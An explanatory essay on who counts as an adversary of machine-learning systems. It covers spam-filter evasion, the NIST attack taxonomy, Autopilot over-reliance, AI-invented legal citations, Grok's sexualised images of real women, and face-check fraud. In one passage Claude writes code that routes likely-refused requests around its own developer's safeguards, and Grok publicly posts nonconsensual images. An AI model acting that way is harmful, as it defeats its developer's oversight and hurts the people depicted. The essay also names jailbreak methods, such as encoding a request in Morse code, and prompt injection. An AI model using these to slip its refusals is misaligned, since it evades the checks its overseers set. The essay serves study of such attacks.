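# Who counts as an adversary against a machine-learning system

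## What makes someone an adversary of a machine-learning system?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Spam filters, chatbots and the checks that compare a selfie with a driving licence all work this way. All of them sometimes fail, usually by accident, because the examples were poor or a user misunderstood the product. But some people deliberately make these systems fail or use them to hurt someone else. Adversarial machine learning studies how they do it.

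An adversary of a machine-learning system is someone or something whose aims oppose those of the party being protected and who acts on the system to pursue those aims. Spam filters, one of the first cases that researchers studied closely, illustrate the difference between an adversary and bad luck.

### The spam filter

Many early spam filters used a method called naive Bayes. The filter's maker counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, using messages that people have already sorted. A word's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. On a linguistics mailing list, "free" would score high and "phoneme" very low. The filter adds up the scores of the words in a new message, plus a term for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold.

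Spam filters worked well until the spammers noticed. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers padded their messages with innocent words and used stray punctuation to break up words that suggested spam. When the filters' makers caught up with those tricks, the spammers found new ones. The filters became less accurate because their success at blocking spam gave spammers a reason to write different spam, not because anything inside the filters had deteriorated.

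Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game and calculated the spammer's best move. When a message scores above the threshold, the spammer can change it, and each change has a cost and lowers the score by some amount. The spammer finds the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the message under the threshold, and makes them only if that total is less than delivery is worth. In the simplest version, adding a word costs 1 and a delivered message is worth 20, so the spammer can add up to about twenty words, starting with the most innocent.

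The test data were 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and the 481 spam messages that the list had received. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when a simulated spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer instead swapped words for synonyms, which is harder because the advertisement still has to make sense. The researchers then built a second filter to account for this spammer. For each incoming message, it also counted the probability of every spam message that the spammer could have disguised as that one. It missed 93 spam messages under the word-adding attack and 164 under the synonym attack.

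The experiment made the task easier for both sides by giving the simulated spammer every parameter of the ordinary filter and giving the second filter the spammer's costs and plan. When the researchers ran the word-adding game for many rounds, the filter's performance swung back and forth between two values. The padding words became signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them, and then they were no longer signs of spam.

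A smaller experiment in the same paper is more useful for telling opposition from random error. Dalvi and colleagues took filters trained on the linguistics list and ran them on a very different collection, in which the legitimate mail was about conferences and jobs. These filters did only slightly worse than filters trained on that collection. So a change in the mail that nobody had aimed at the filter did little harm, while about twenty words chosen to defeat it made it fail completely. The experiment covered only one pair of collections.

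Engineers use the term concept drift for ordinary change in the data, and they have methods for tracking it. Those methods let the data change over time but, as Dalvi and colleagues put it, "do not allow this change to be a function of the classifier itself". That assumption holds for fog, which does not thicken because a car's camera has improved, but it fails for an adversary, who changes the data in response to the classifier.

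An adversary also makes ordinary testing inadequate. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Testing like this may be good enough for accidents, but an adversary can search for the one bad input and then use it every time. A tester worried about accidents can estimate the average loss over typical inputs from a few hundred samples. To prepare for an adversary, the tester needs to know the largest loss that any permitted alteration of each input could cause, which sampling will not find. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, similarly distinguish minimising risk over a fairly stable distribution from playing a game against an opponent who responds to the defender's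 moves.

### Where someone can interfere

In training, an algorithm receives examples, often with the right answers attached, and picks the function from some family that has the smallest total error on them. In deployment, the owner runs that function on new inputs. This procedure usually relies on stationarity, the assumption that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. An adversary can break that assumption by manipulating either the training data or the inputs the model receives in deployment.

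In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks on machine-learning systems, using the example of a detector that watches a computer network for break-ins. Causative attacks tamper with the detector's training, while exploratory attacks probe the finished detector for gaps. An attacker of either sort might want to get one particular break-in past the detector, to get any break-in past it, or to cause so many false alarms that the administrator switches it off. Barreno and colleagues also saw a problem with models that keep learning after release, because the continuous training that helps a detector adapt to legitimate changes also gives an attacker the chance to shift its behaviour a little at a time.

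The standard vocabulary now comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five of its terms matter most.

Evasion means shaping an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Examples include the padded spam and the black and white stickers that researchers used to make a classifier misread road signs. Poisoning means corrupting the data or the model during training so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Developers of large models often gather training text from published lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and change their content. Model extraction means working out a model's parameters or structure, usually by sending it queries and studying the outputs. Attackers often use extraction to prepare for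 another attack, since knowing a model's internals lets them design much stronger evasion.

The other two apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model receives its operator's instructions, its user's question and any fetched documents through a single channel, and nothing reliably marks which parts are instructions to follow. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user or operator. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer has trained or told it to refuse. Putting the request in Morse code sometimes works, because the model can decode Morse code but its refusal training didn't cover it.

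Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include a user typing something to override the operator's instructions, so many jailbreaks also count as prompt injections under their definition. It still helps to distinguish jailbreaks from attacks that place instructions in a web page or an email, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in these other attacks.

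### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. They list four goals. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely service. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts confidential information, such as training data or the model's parameters. Misuse, which applies only to generative systems (those that produce text or images, for example), means getting around the owner's restrictions.

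Capability covers what the attacker can control or do: change the training data, labels, source code, model parameters, inputs, or documents that the system will fetch, or only send queries. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker sees only its answers. Even with black-box access, recent methods typically find an input that evades the model in fewer than 1,000 queries.

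| Attack | Stage | Goal in the NIST scheme | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Integrity | Control over the input |
| Poisoning | Training | Mostly availability or integrity | Control over some training data, or over the model |
| Model extraction | Use | Privacy | Usually just the ability to send queries |
| Prompt injection | Use | Any of the four | Ability to send queries, or to alter something the model will read |
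| Jailbreak | Use | Misuse | Ability to send queries |

The taxonomy leaves out failures that occur without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but someone investigating a failure doesn't yet know whether an adversary caused it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict the results of their own actions, covers both kinds of failure in one framework. A robot may lose track of an obstacle because its data were incomplete or because someone tampered with its camera feed, and it will hit the obstacle either way. An investigator needs to separate these causes to work out who or what was responsible, but can trace how the error spread along the same path in both cases.

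The word "goal" also has a narrower meaning in the taxonomy than in ordinary speech. It refers to the property of the system that the attacker violates, regardless of motive, so a benefit cheat and a dissident who both defeat a face-recognition camera are classified as having the same goal.

A threat model is a written statement of who may attack a particular system, what they want, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. It is more specific than a taxonomy, which lists what attackers in general might do. The simulated spammer came with a threat model that included a limit of twenty words, but a good one is much harder to write for a real product. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim to have defended a model means little without a threat model, because nobody can say what would refute it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar machines, applies this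 point to attacks. Comparing the success rate for triggering a hidden backdoor with the success rate for confusing a camera with a printed patch is a mistake, because the two rates measure different risks.

### Target and tool

In all the spam examples the system is the target, in that the adversary wants it to make a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues report a large real case in which ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People held up photographs or videos of someone else, wore masks or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits that were not theirs. Real attackers often use methods this crude. In another case, researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as adversarial. The phishers had used cropping, masking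 and blurring, and none of the field's optimisation methods.

An adversary can also use a system as a tool to harm someone else. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to write a convincing letter from a bank, then send it to a pensioner. The chatbot has worked as designed, in the sense that it wrote a good letter. The user got what they wanted, and the chatbot's owner has lost nothing and may have earned a fee. The victim is neither owner nor user and may never have heard of the product, so the abuse hurts someone other than the people best placed to notice it.

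This second case fits the NIST scheme badly, because the scheme defines misuse as deliberately circumventing technical restrictions. Under that definition, the fraudster attacked the system if it took a jailbreak to get the letter, but not if the chatbot wrote it on request, even though the pensioner loses the same amount of money either way.

Qi and colleagues describe the difference as one between security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders, and safety, which protects the outside world from the system. They apply this distinction to a dispute about jailbreaks. Sceptics argue that the danger is small because the bomb-making advice from a jailbroken model tends to be naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues answer that a guardrail an attacker can break is a security failure whatever the model then produces, and that the practice of defending guardrails will matter more as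 models get more capable. Both claims can be true, because a jailbreak attacks the system as a target in order to use it as a tool, and an attacker can fully break the guardrail yet get little useful help from the model.

### Four questions

Official definitions of "adversary" conflict, even in easy cases. The *adversary* entry in NIST's online glossary lists three. The first covers anybody who does or intends "detrimental activities". The second covers anybody who lacks authorisation for some information or works to defeat its protections. The third, written for random-number generators, requires malice. A tester whom a company pays to break its defences is an adversary under the second definition but not the third, because the tester intends no harm. The IADC Lexicon's *Adversary* entry, which reprints a definition from the US Department of Homeland Security, adds that an adversary may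 be hypothetical, for use in exercises, and may intend harm without being able to do it.

It is more useful to ask four separate questions about any actor:

1. Do the actor's aims oppose those of the protected party?
2. Is the act deliberate?
3. Does the actor adapt?
4. Does the actor have permission?

The first two determine whether someone is an adversary. The spammer meets both. A customer who pastes the wrong file into a chatbot is not an adversary, however much damage follows, but intent often can't be inferred from a single request.

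The third question affects how much a successful defence proves. An adaptive adversary sees how a defence responds and changes method, so past tests are weak evidence of how well the defence will work later. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that got past 13 existing defences against evasion by tailoring attacks to them. Carlini and colleagues say that testing a defence only against attacks designed without it in mind is "of very limited utility". That is right for research on defences, but perhaps too strong for a business whose actual opponents only crop and blur images.

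People most often confuse the question of whose side an actor is on with whether the actor has permission. Dalvi and colleagues list as adversaries merchants who keep changing their websites so that price-comparison bots cannot read them. These merchants need no one's permission to change their own pages, but they are still adversaries of the bot's owner. The paid tester attacks with permission. Permission affects what the owner can do about an actor, through contracts or the police, but it doesn't show whose side the actor is on.

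### An adversary to whom?

Who counts as an adversary of a machine-learning system depends on who is being protected. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) points out that the announcement never specified safe from whom, or deceived by whom. A protester and a bank robber who wear masks are both evading face recognition, and the police force that runs the camera may see no difference between them. Both are adversaries to the police, but the protester's adversary is the police force itself.

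Albert and colleagues sketch a hypothetical scenario of how this could escalate. Protesters cover their faces, and the state buys software that recognises faces despite the covering. The protesters then wear patterned clothing that confuses the software, and the state makes the software harder to fool. When they try specially printed glasses, the state stops using faces and identifies people by their walk. A security engineer would ordinarily record each of the state's moves as an improved defence, but each one leaves the protesters more exposed.

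Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The NIST taxonomy classifies it as an attack on privacy, but the person doing it can be the one whose privacy is at stake. Albert and colleagues describe someone using it to learn whether a face-recognition company has trained on their photograph, perhaps with a lawsuit in mind.

*Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined the social impact statements in 88 papers on attacks and defences from NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these statements, 38 treated attackers as bad and defenders as good, 8 rejected that view, and 42 gave no clear position. Resistance to attack was treated as good regardless of what the system was for in 62 of them. The statements are weak evidence of what the researchers believed, since 58 mostly restated the paper's conclusions.

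Once we specify who is being protected, whether someone's aims oppose theirs is a question of fact, and the answer can change if we specify a different party. Barreno and colleagues had already noticed a version of this in proposing a defence that feeds false information to anyone probing the detector. They remarked that it swaps the roles, because the attacker is then trying to learn from data that an opponent has corrupted.

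## Where does accidental misuse end and deliberate abuse begin?

An adversary has opposed aims and acts deliberately, but it is often harder to establish that someone acted deliberately than that their aims were opposed. The terms "misuse" and "abuse" don't help, because engineers, lawmakers and AI companies use them differently.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into four groups. Use is switching the automation on or off by choice. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused automation in this sense when the navigation system failed and they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Disuse is relying on automation too little. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without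 due regard for how well people will then perform. The operator gets whatever work is left over, which Parasuraman and Riley point out can itself lead to misuse and disuse.

So the 1997 scheme doesn't require anyone to intend harm, and a user can't commit abuse under it. Misuse now usually means any use outside a system's purpose or rules, whether or not the user means harm, and abuse means deliberate misuse by someone who intends or accepts the harm. But the newer usage tends to hide the older scheme's valid point that bad design can make ordinary users careless.

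Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The intended purpose depends on what the provider says in its advertisements as well as its manual, so a company would struggle to advertise a product for one use and then disclaim that use in the small print. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it seems to cover deliberate abuse too, if that abuse was reasonably foreseeable.

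Article 9, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as normal use for as long as the system is in service. The provider should first remove or reduce the risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and then give information and training to the organisations that will use the system. The duty covers only risks that design or information can reasonably reduce, and the remaining risk has to be acceptable but need not be zero. The drafting is a little loose, because one clause ties the duty to take measures to the risks of intended use alone, while a later paragraph refers to reducing all the risks that the provider has evaluated, which would include misuse.

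### Honest error and over-reliance

Tesla's Autopilot holds a car's speed, distance and lane while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, investigated the feature and analysed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set about half aside, in some cases because the data were too thin or the other vehicle was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups. In 111 crashes, the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road, which is about as close to an honest error as misuse gets. In 211, which look like over-reliance, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In the last 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road, in conditions where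 Tesla advised against using the system.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to check that they were paying attention, which had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. Without a crash rate, this count can't show whether Teslas on Autopilot crash more often than other cars, but the crashes do show what mistakes drivers made.

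Fortune (2022) reported that, at an earlier stage of the investigation, NHTSA noted that these drivers had often kept their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, and still did nothing to avoid the crash. The car was checking for hands on the wheel, but avoiding the crash depended on the driver's attention. Where video was available, drivers should have seen the parked emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact, which is about 250 metres at 70 miles per hour.

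Because a single crash tends to look like the fault of one careless driver, it can take a couple of hundred similar ones to suggest that something about the car is making drivers careless. NHTSA opened an investigation after a driver died using Autopilot in 2016, and closed it without identifying a defect trend. In December 2023, Tesla recalled some two million vehicles to improve the warnings. The following April, NHTSA closed a later investigation and opened another to find out whether the recall had worked.

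In August 2025, a Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver, George McGee. McGee had driven a Tesla on Autopilot through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, as Claims Journal (2026) reported, and returned a verdict of $243 million against it. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she said that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

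Tesla's appeal is pending, and business groups support it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to what it sees as a new duty to fit cars with non-standard features. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that $200 million in punitive damages makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a jury can find that the driver caused most of the crash and still think the company behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. Whether Florida law allows so large a punishment on these facts is a separate question.

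Part of the case against Tesla concerns what it told drivers. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a man who died when his car, on Autopilot, hit a fire engine parked across the road. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that the judge had earlier called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. But the system isn't always to blame when a Tesla crashes. After a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

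Lawyers' over-reliance on chatbots is easier to count. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected such decisions in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

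Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. But some involve professionals who ought to know better. Charlotin lists an arbitrator in Québec whose award a court annulled because it relied on authorities that didn't exist, and a New York lawyer who blamed computer viruses and had to pay $1,500.

The problem may have peaked. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin puts the decline down mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But he keeps finding older decisions, so the counts for recent quarters may rise. If the quarterly figures are right, the database now holds about 940 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it held when 2026 began.

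These cases also show that the same act can move along the spectrum as its risks become better known. In early 2023, a lawyer could plausibly claim not to know that chatbots invent court cases. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief in late 2026 has had three years of headlines about the problem, and is much closer to accepting the harm than to being surprised by it.

### Breaking the rules knowingly

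Some drivers of older Teslas jammed an orange or a ball into the steering wheel. InsideEVs explains that this put enough pressure on the wheel for the car to register a pair of hands. A driver who does this knows the rule and deliberately defeats a safeguard, but presumably doesn't want to hit anyone and would be the first to suffer in a crash. The driver wants to arrive, like everyone else on the road, and so isn't their adversary in any useful sense.

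A pressure sensor is a reasonable way to remind forgetful drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel, but it doesn't stop a driver who wedges a piece of fruit into the wheel to imitate a hand. The engineer who designs the hands-on check has to treat that driver as an attacker, even though the driver is also one of the people the check protects. Tesla addressed the trick in later models.

Other people break rules to gain something at the rule-maker's expense. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the platform's developers routed traffic through the United States to hide its origin. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, their software sent it to a competitor's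 model instead. They also wrote an automated test that fed the software prompts Claude would normally refuse and failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers had described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals.

The resellers were adversaries of Anthropic because they deliberately worked to defeat its restrictions, though nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they wanted anyone to fall ill. They wanted to keep their customers, who were annoyed by refusals. They also adapted to Anthropic's response. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, the operator regained access within days.

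### Deliberate harm without skill

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X. Around the end of 2025, users found that if they asked it to edit a photograph of a real woman to undress her or put her in a bikini, it would post the result publicly. They didn't need technical skill or a separate program.

Two groups estimated how often this happened. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson of the *New York Times* counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in the nine days from 31 December. They ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find images containing women and one to judge whether the images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. By what they call a conservative estimate, at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images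 of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It judged about 65% of them to be sexualised images of men, women or children, including 101 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives a total of 4.6 million images for that period. At the same rates, about three million of those would be sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

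The second estimate is higher partly because it covers men and children. Its definition of "sexualised" is also broad, including anyone in underwear or swimwear whether or not they consented, so the picture Musk shared on 31 December of himself in a bikini would count. Neither figure counts victims. But even the lower one is far larger than what came before. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for this kind of material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

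X held the users responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported the company's announcement that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This is partly fair, because the users picked the women and typed the requests, and many must have known that the women would object. It is the clearest case of abuse so far.

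The company may still be partly responsible. In the nine days before Musk's posts, Grok had made 311,762 images of all kinds, so output rose about fourteenfold over the New Year. The number of people who wanted such pictures is unlikely to have risen that much in a week, but everyone could now see how easy they were to make. When X restricted image-making to paying users on 8 January, the number of images fell sharply, which suggests that the company could have prevented much of the harm earlier.

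The Florida jury had to divide responsibility into shares that added up to 100%, but outside a courtroom, blaming one party more doesn't require blaming another less. A man who asks for a degrading picture of a colleague can be entirely to blame for asking, and the company can still be to blame for offering to make and publish it.

Regulators have mostly investigated the company's role. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026 that could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Later that month, the European Commission announced its own investigation in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network, which X could have failed to do without intending harm.

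Progress has been slow. X said in mid-January that it would stop Grok's account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothes, but the restriction didn't cover Grok's own app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok still hosted such pictures. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images, and in October it was still issuing updates on the Grok inquiry, in *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

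### When nobody can tell

There is little doubt about what the Grok users wanted, but the scientists who reached Claude through resellers and disguised accounts are much harder to classify. Anthropic describes five cases of working scientists whose research on viruses or toxins could serve medicine or weapons. The company withholds their names, institutions and countries, and says it doesn't assert that any of them intended harm.

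Anthropic screens biology requests with a classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous ones. In the first of five cases, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a virus in work planned for a military research institute. In the second, it kept a researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. It blocked little or nothing in the other three. One customer of a reseller had Claude draft an entire grant application in about an hour. Two other users worked on toxins in projects they described largely in terms of new medicines.

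Anthropic built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge original research, so it let the toxin work through as intended. Anthropic also argues that no classifier could judge such research. Turning a toxin into a painkiller takes much of the same knowledge as turning it into a weapon, so the request looks the same whichever the scientist has in mind. People who mean harm have good reason to describe their work as medicine. Scientists may also not know what their work is for. Thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and most believed that they were doing basic or defensive research, so even perfect knowledge of their intentions would have given the wrong answer. Anthropic adds that people who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated.

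So Anthropic acted partly on facts it could establish. It banned the accounts in the toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service. It also looked at who employed the scientists and how they had hidden themselves, and it now favours limiting the most capable biology tools to verified users.

A rule based on location is easy to enforce, but location is a poor guide to intent. A scientist in one of these countries has to disguise their location to use Claude even for a harmless project, so the disguise reveals very little about the purpose. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Other signals reveal more about intent but are still ambiguous. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins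 vague in progress reports, which could be concealment or a scientist's usual caution before publishing. Outsiders can't judge which, because the identifying details are secret.

### Does intent matter if the harm is the same?

There is a decent argument that intent matters less than people think. Naibel Benavides Leon's family would still have lost her if the driver had hit her deliberately. A company can't know what its users intend, and its duty to plan for foreseeable misuse applies whether or not they mean harm. If Grok is unable to digitally undress people in photographs, that protects them regardless of who asks or why.

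This works well where a designer can rule out the harm without much burden on anyone else, but badly for the toxin research, where blocking everyone would also block the work on painkillers. Intent also strongly affects which remedy will work, because people who make mistakes respond to different things than people who are trying to cause harm.

Threats do little to prevent honest errors, because people don't know they are making them. Better design can help. A clearer signal that the steering has switched off might have kept some of the 111 drivers from leaving the road. The invented citations are a rough test of the same idea. Courts fined and reprimanded people throughout 2025, but the cases kept multiplying. Charlotin attributes the apparent fall in 2026 mostly to better tools. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that judges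 were also getting stricter, so deterrence may have contributed.

If deterrence worked, it probably worked mainly on lawyers, because it requires someone who knows the rule, has something at stake and expects to be back in court. In Charlotin's entries for spring 2026, people representing themselves mostly got a warning. They may never file another case, and they have no licence to lose. Lawyers paid from $1,000 to $17,200, and judges referred some of them to the bar.

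Warnings are close to useless against deliberate abuse. Telling a Tesla driver that Autopilot needs supervision may correct a misunderstanding, but a man who makes a picture to humiliate a woman already intends the harm that a warning would describe. The remaining options are to remove the capability, punish the user or ban them. Banning a driver who nudged the steering by accident would be absurd, and bans work least well on the people most determined to get back in. The resellers whom Anthropic banned in May were rebuilding their platform within weeks, using new subscriptions under new identities. A scientist with a harmless project and a single account, by contrast, would have lost access.

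## What do criminals do to and with machine-learning systems?

Criminals' intent is less in doubt than the toxin researchers' was. Someone who takes out a loan in a stranger's name knows that the stranger and the lender would both object. The role of machine learning varies from crime to crime. A criminal may have to get past a model to get the money, or may use a model to do some of the work. Lately, criminals have also begun stealing access to AI models.

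### Getting past the check

The fraudsters who tried to fool ID.me's identity checks often used masks and photographs. Two people in Shanghai had more success against a similar check, which they fooled for somewhat less than two years. They set up a shell company and issued fake invoices through a government tax system that used face recognition to confirm people's identities. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that they bought high-definition photographs and personal data on an online black market. Face checks often ask people to nod or blink, because a photograph can't, so the fraudsters animated the photographs to do both. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, includes the case in ATLAS, its collection of attacks on AI systems.

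Accounts of the case disagree about how much money the pair took. MITRE (2023) puts the losses at over $77 million, and an entry in a public database of AI failures, AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), says the pair collected that much. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* says they allegedly netted 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. But the South China Morning Post gives $76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices. If that is right, the pair probably made much less, because the amount on an invoice isn't money anyone has received.

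Beating a face check doesn't guarantee a profit either. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* describes a Hong Kong group that used a face-swapping program and identity cards stolen from at least eight people. The group opened 54 bank accounts and made as many as 90 loan applications in less than a year. Lenders granted only four loans, worth about US$26,000 in total, a poor return for six people. The face-swapping evidently worked well enough to open accounts, but lenders can refuse an applicant for many other reasons.

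Some groups pay for access to real identities instead of stealing them. In 2025 police in Vietnam arrested 14 people for allegedly laundering $38.4 million from a gambling website. According to Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof*, the gang's leader hired local people to open bank accounts in their own names and provide short videos, and the gang used AI to produce fake face scans. The banks didn't know who was moving the money.

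Other groups supply the fakes. Police in Qingdao, in eastern China, broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 videos of moving faces, which fraudsters used to register false accounts. That figure comes from the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), an AI-written summary on the organisation's incident monitor, so the details need some caution.

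The same monitor includes a case from Murcia, Spain, in which a man used software that changed his face in real time to apply for electronic signature certificates. According to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026), he had made 38 attempts under more than 30 identities when the software briefly failed and showed his own face. Police know about him because of that failure, so some similar fraud presumably goes undetected when the software is more reliable.

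The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) analysed 17 face-swapping tools and found many of them imperfect, but some could already impersonate a person live and well enough to undermine a bank's identity checks. Criminals may not need a specialised tool. DeshGujarat's *Ahmedabad Police Arrest Assam Trio for AI-Based Cyber Fraud Using Fake Biometrics* (2026) reports that police in Ahmedabad, India, arrested three men in May 2026. According to the police, the men used Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to duplicate victims' biometrics and get past another company's checks, then opened bank accounts and took out loans in the victims' names.

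### How much money is involved?

In synthetic identity fraud, a criminal combines real and invented details to make up a person who doesn't exist, then borrows in that person's name. This fraud is very hard to measure because there is no real customer to notice strange charges on a bank statement, and a lender can easily mistake it for an ordinary bad debt.

The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) cites an estimate of over $35 billion in losses for 2023. A second estimate, reported by CFO Dive, projects $3.1 billion for 2026, but it covers only unsecured credit in the United States, such as credit cards and personal loans, which explains at least some of the gap. Companies that sell fraud protection contributed to both estimates. The second report calls the trend a "defining strategic threat", but its figures rise from $1.8 billion in 2020, which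 is growth of between 9% and 10% a year. The problem is serious and getting steadily worse, but this doesn't look like a sudden change caused by AI.

Official figures are firmer but count different things. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, found that 1.6 million of the reports that financial institutions filed in 2021 involved the abuse of identity checks. They made up 42% of all reports and covered $212 billion in suspicious activity, a much broader measure than money lost. These reports also predate ChatGPT, so criminals were getting around identity checks on a large scale without it. By November 2024, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024), the bureau was seeing a jump in reports that mentioned suspected deepfakes.

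In its report for 2025, the FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The complaints include cases of forged identity documents, cloned voices and fake social-media profiles. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts losses from all reported internet crime at $20.877 billion, so complaints that mentioned AI made up about 4% of losses. The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote the messages that fooled them. The FBI said its AI figures might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

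### The 832 banned accounts

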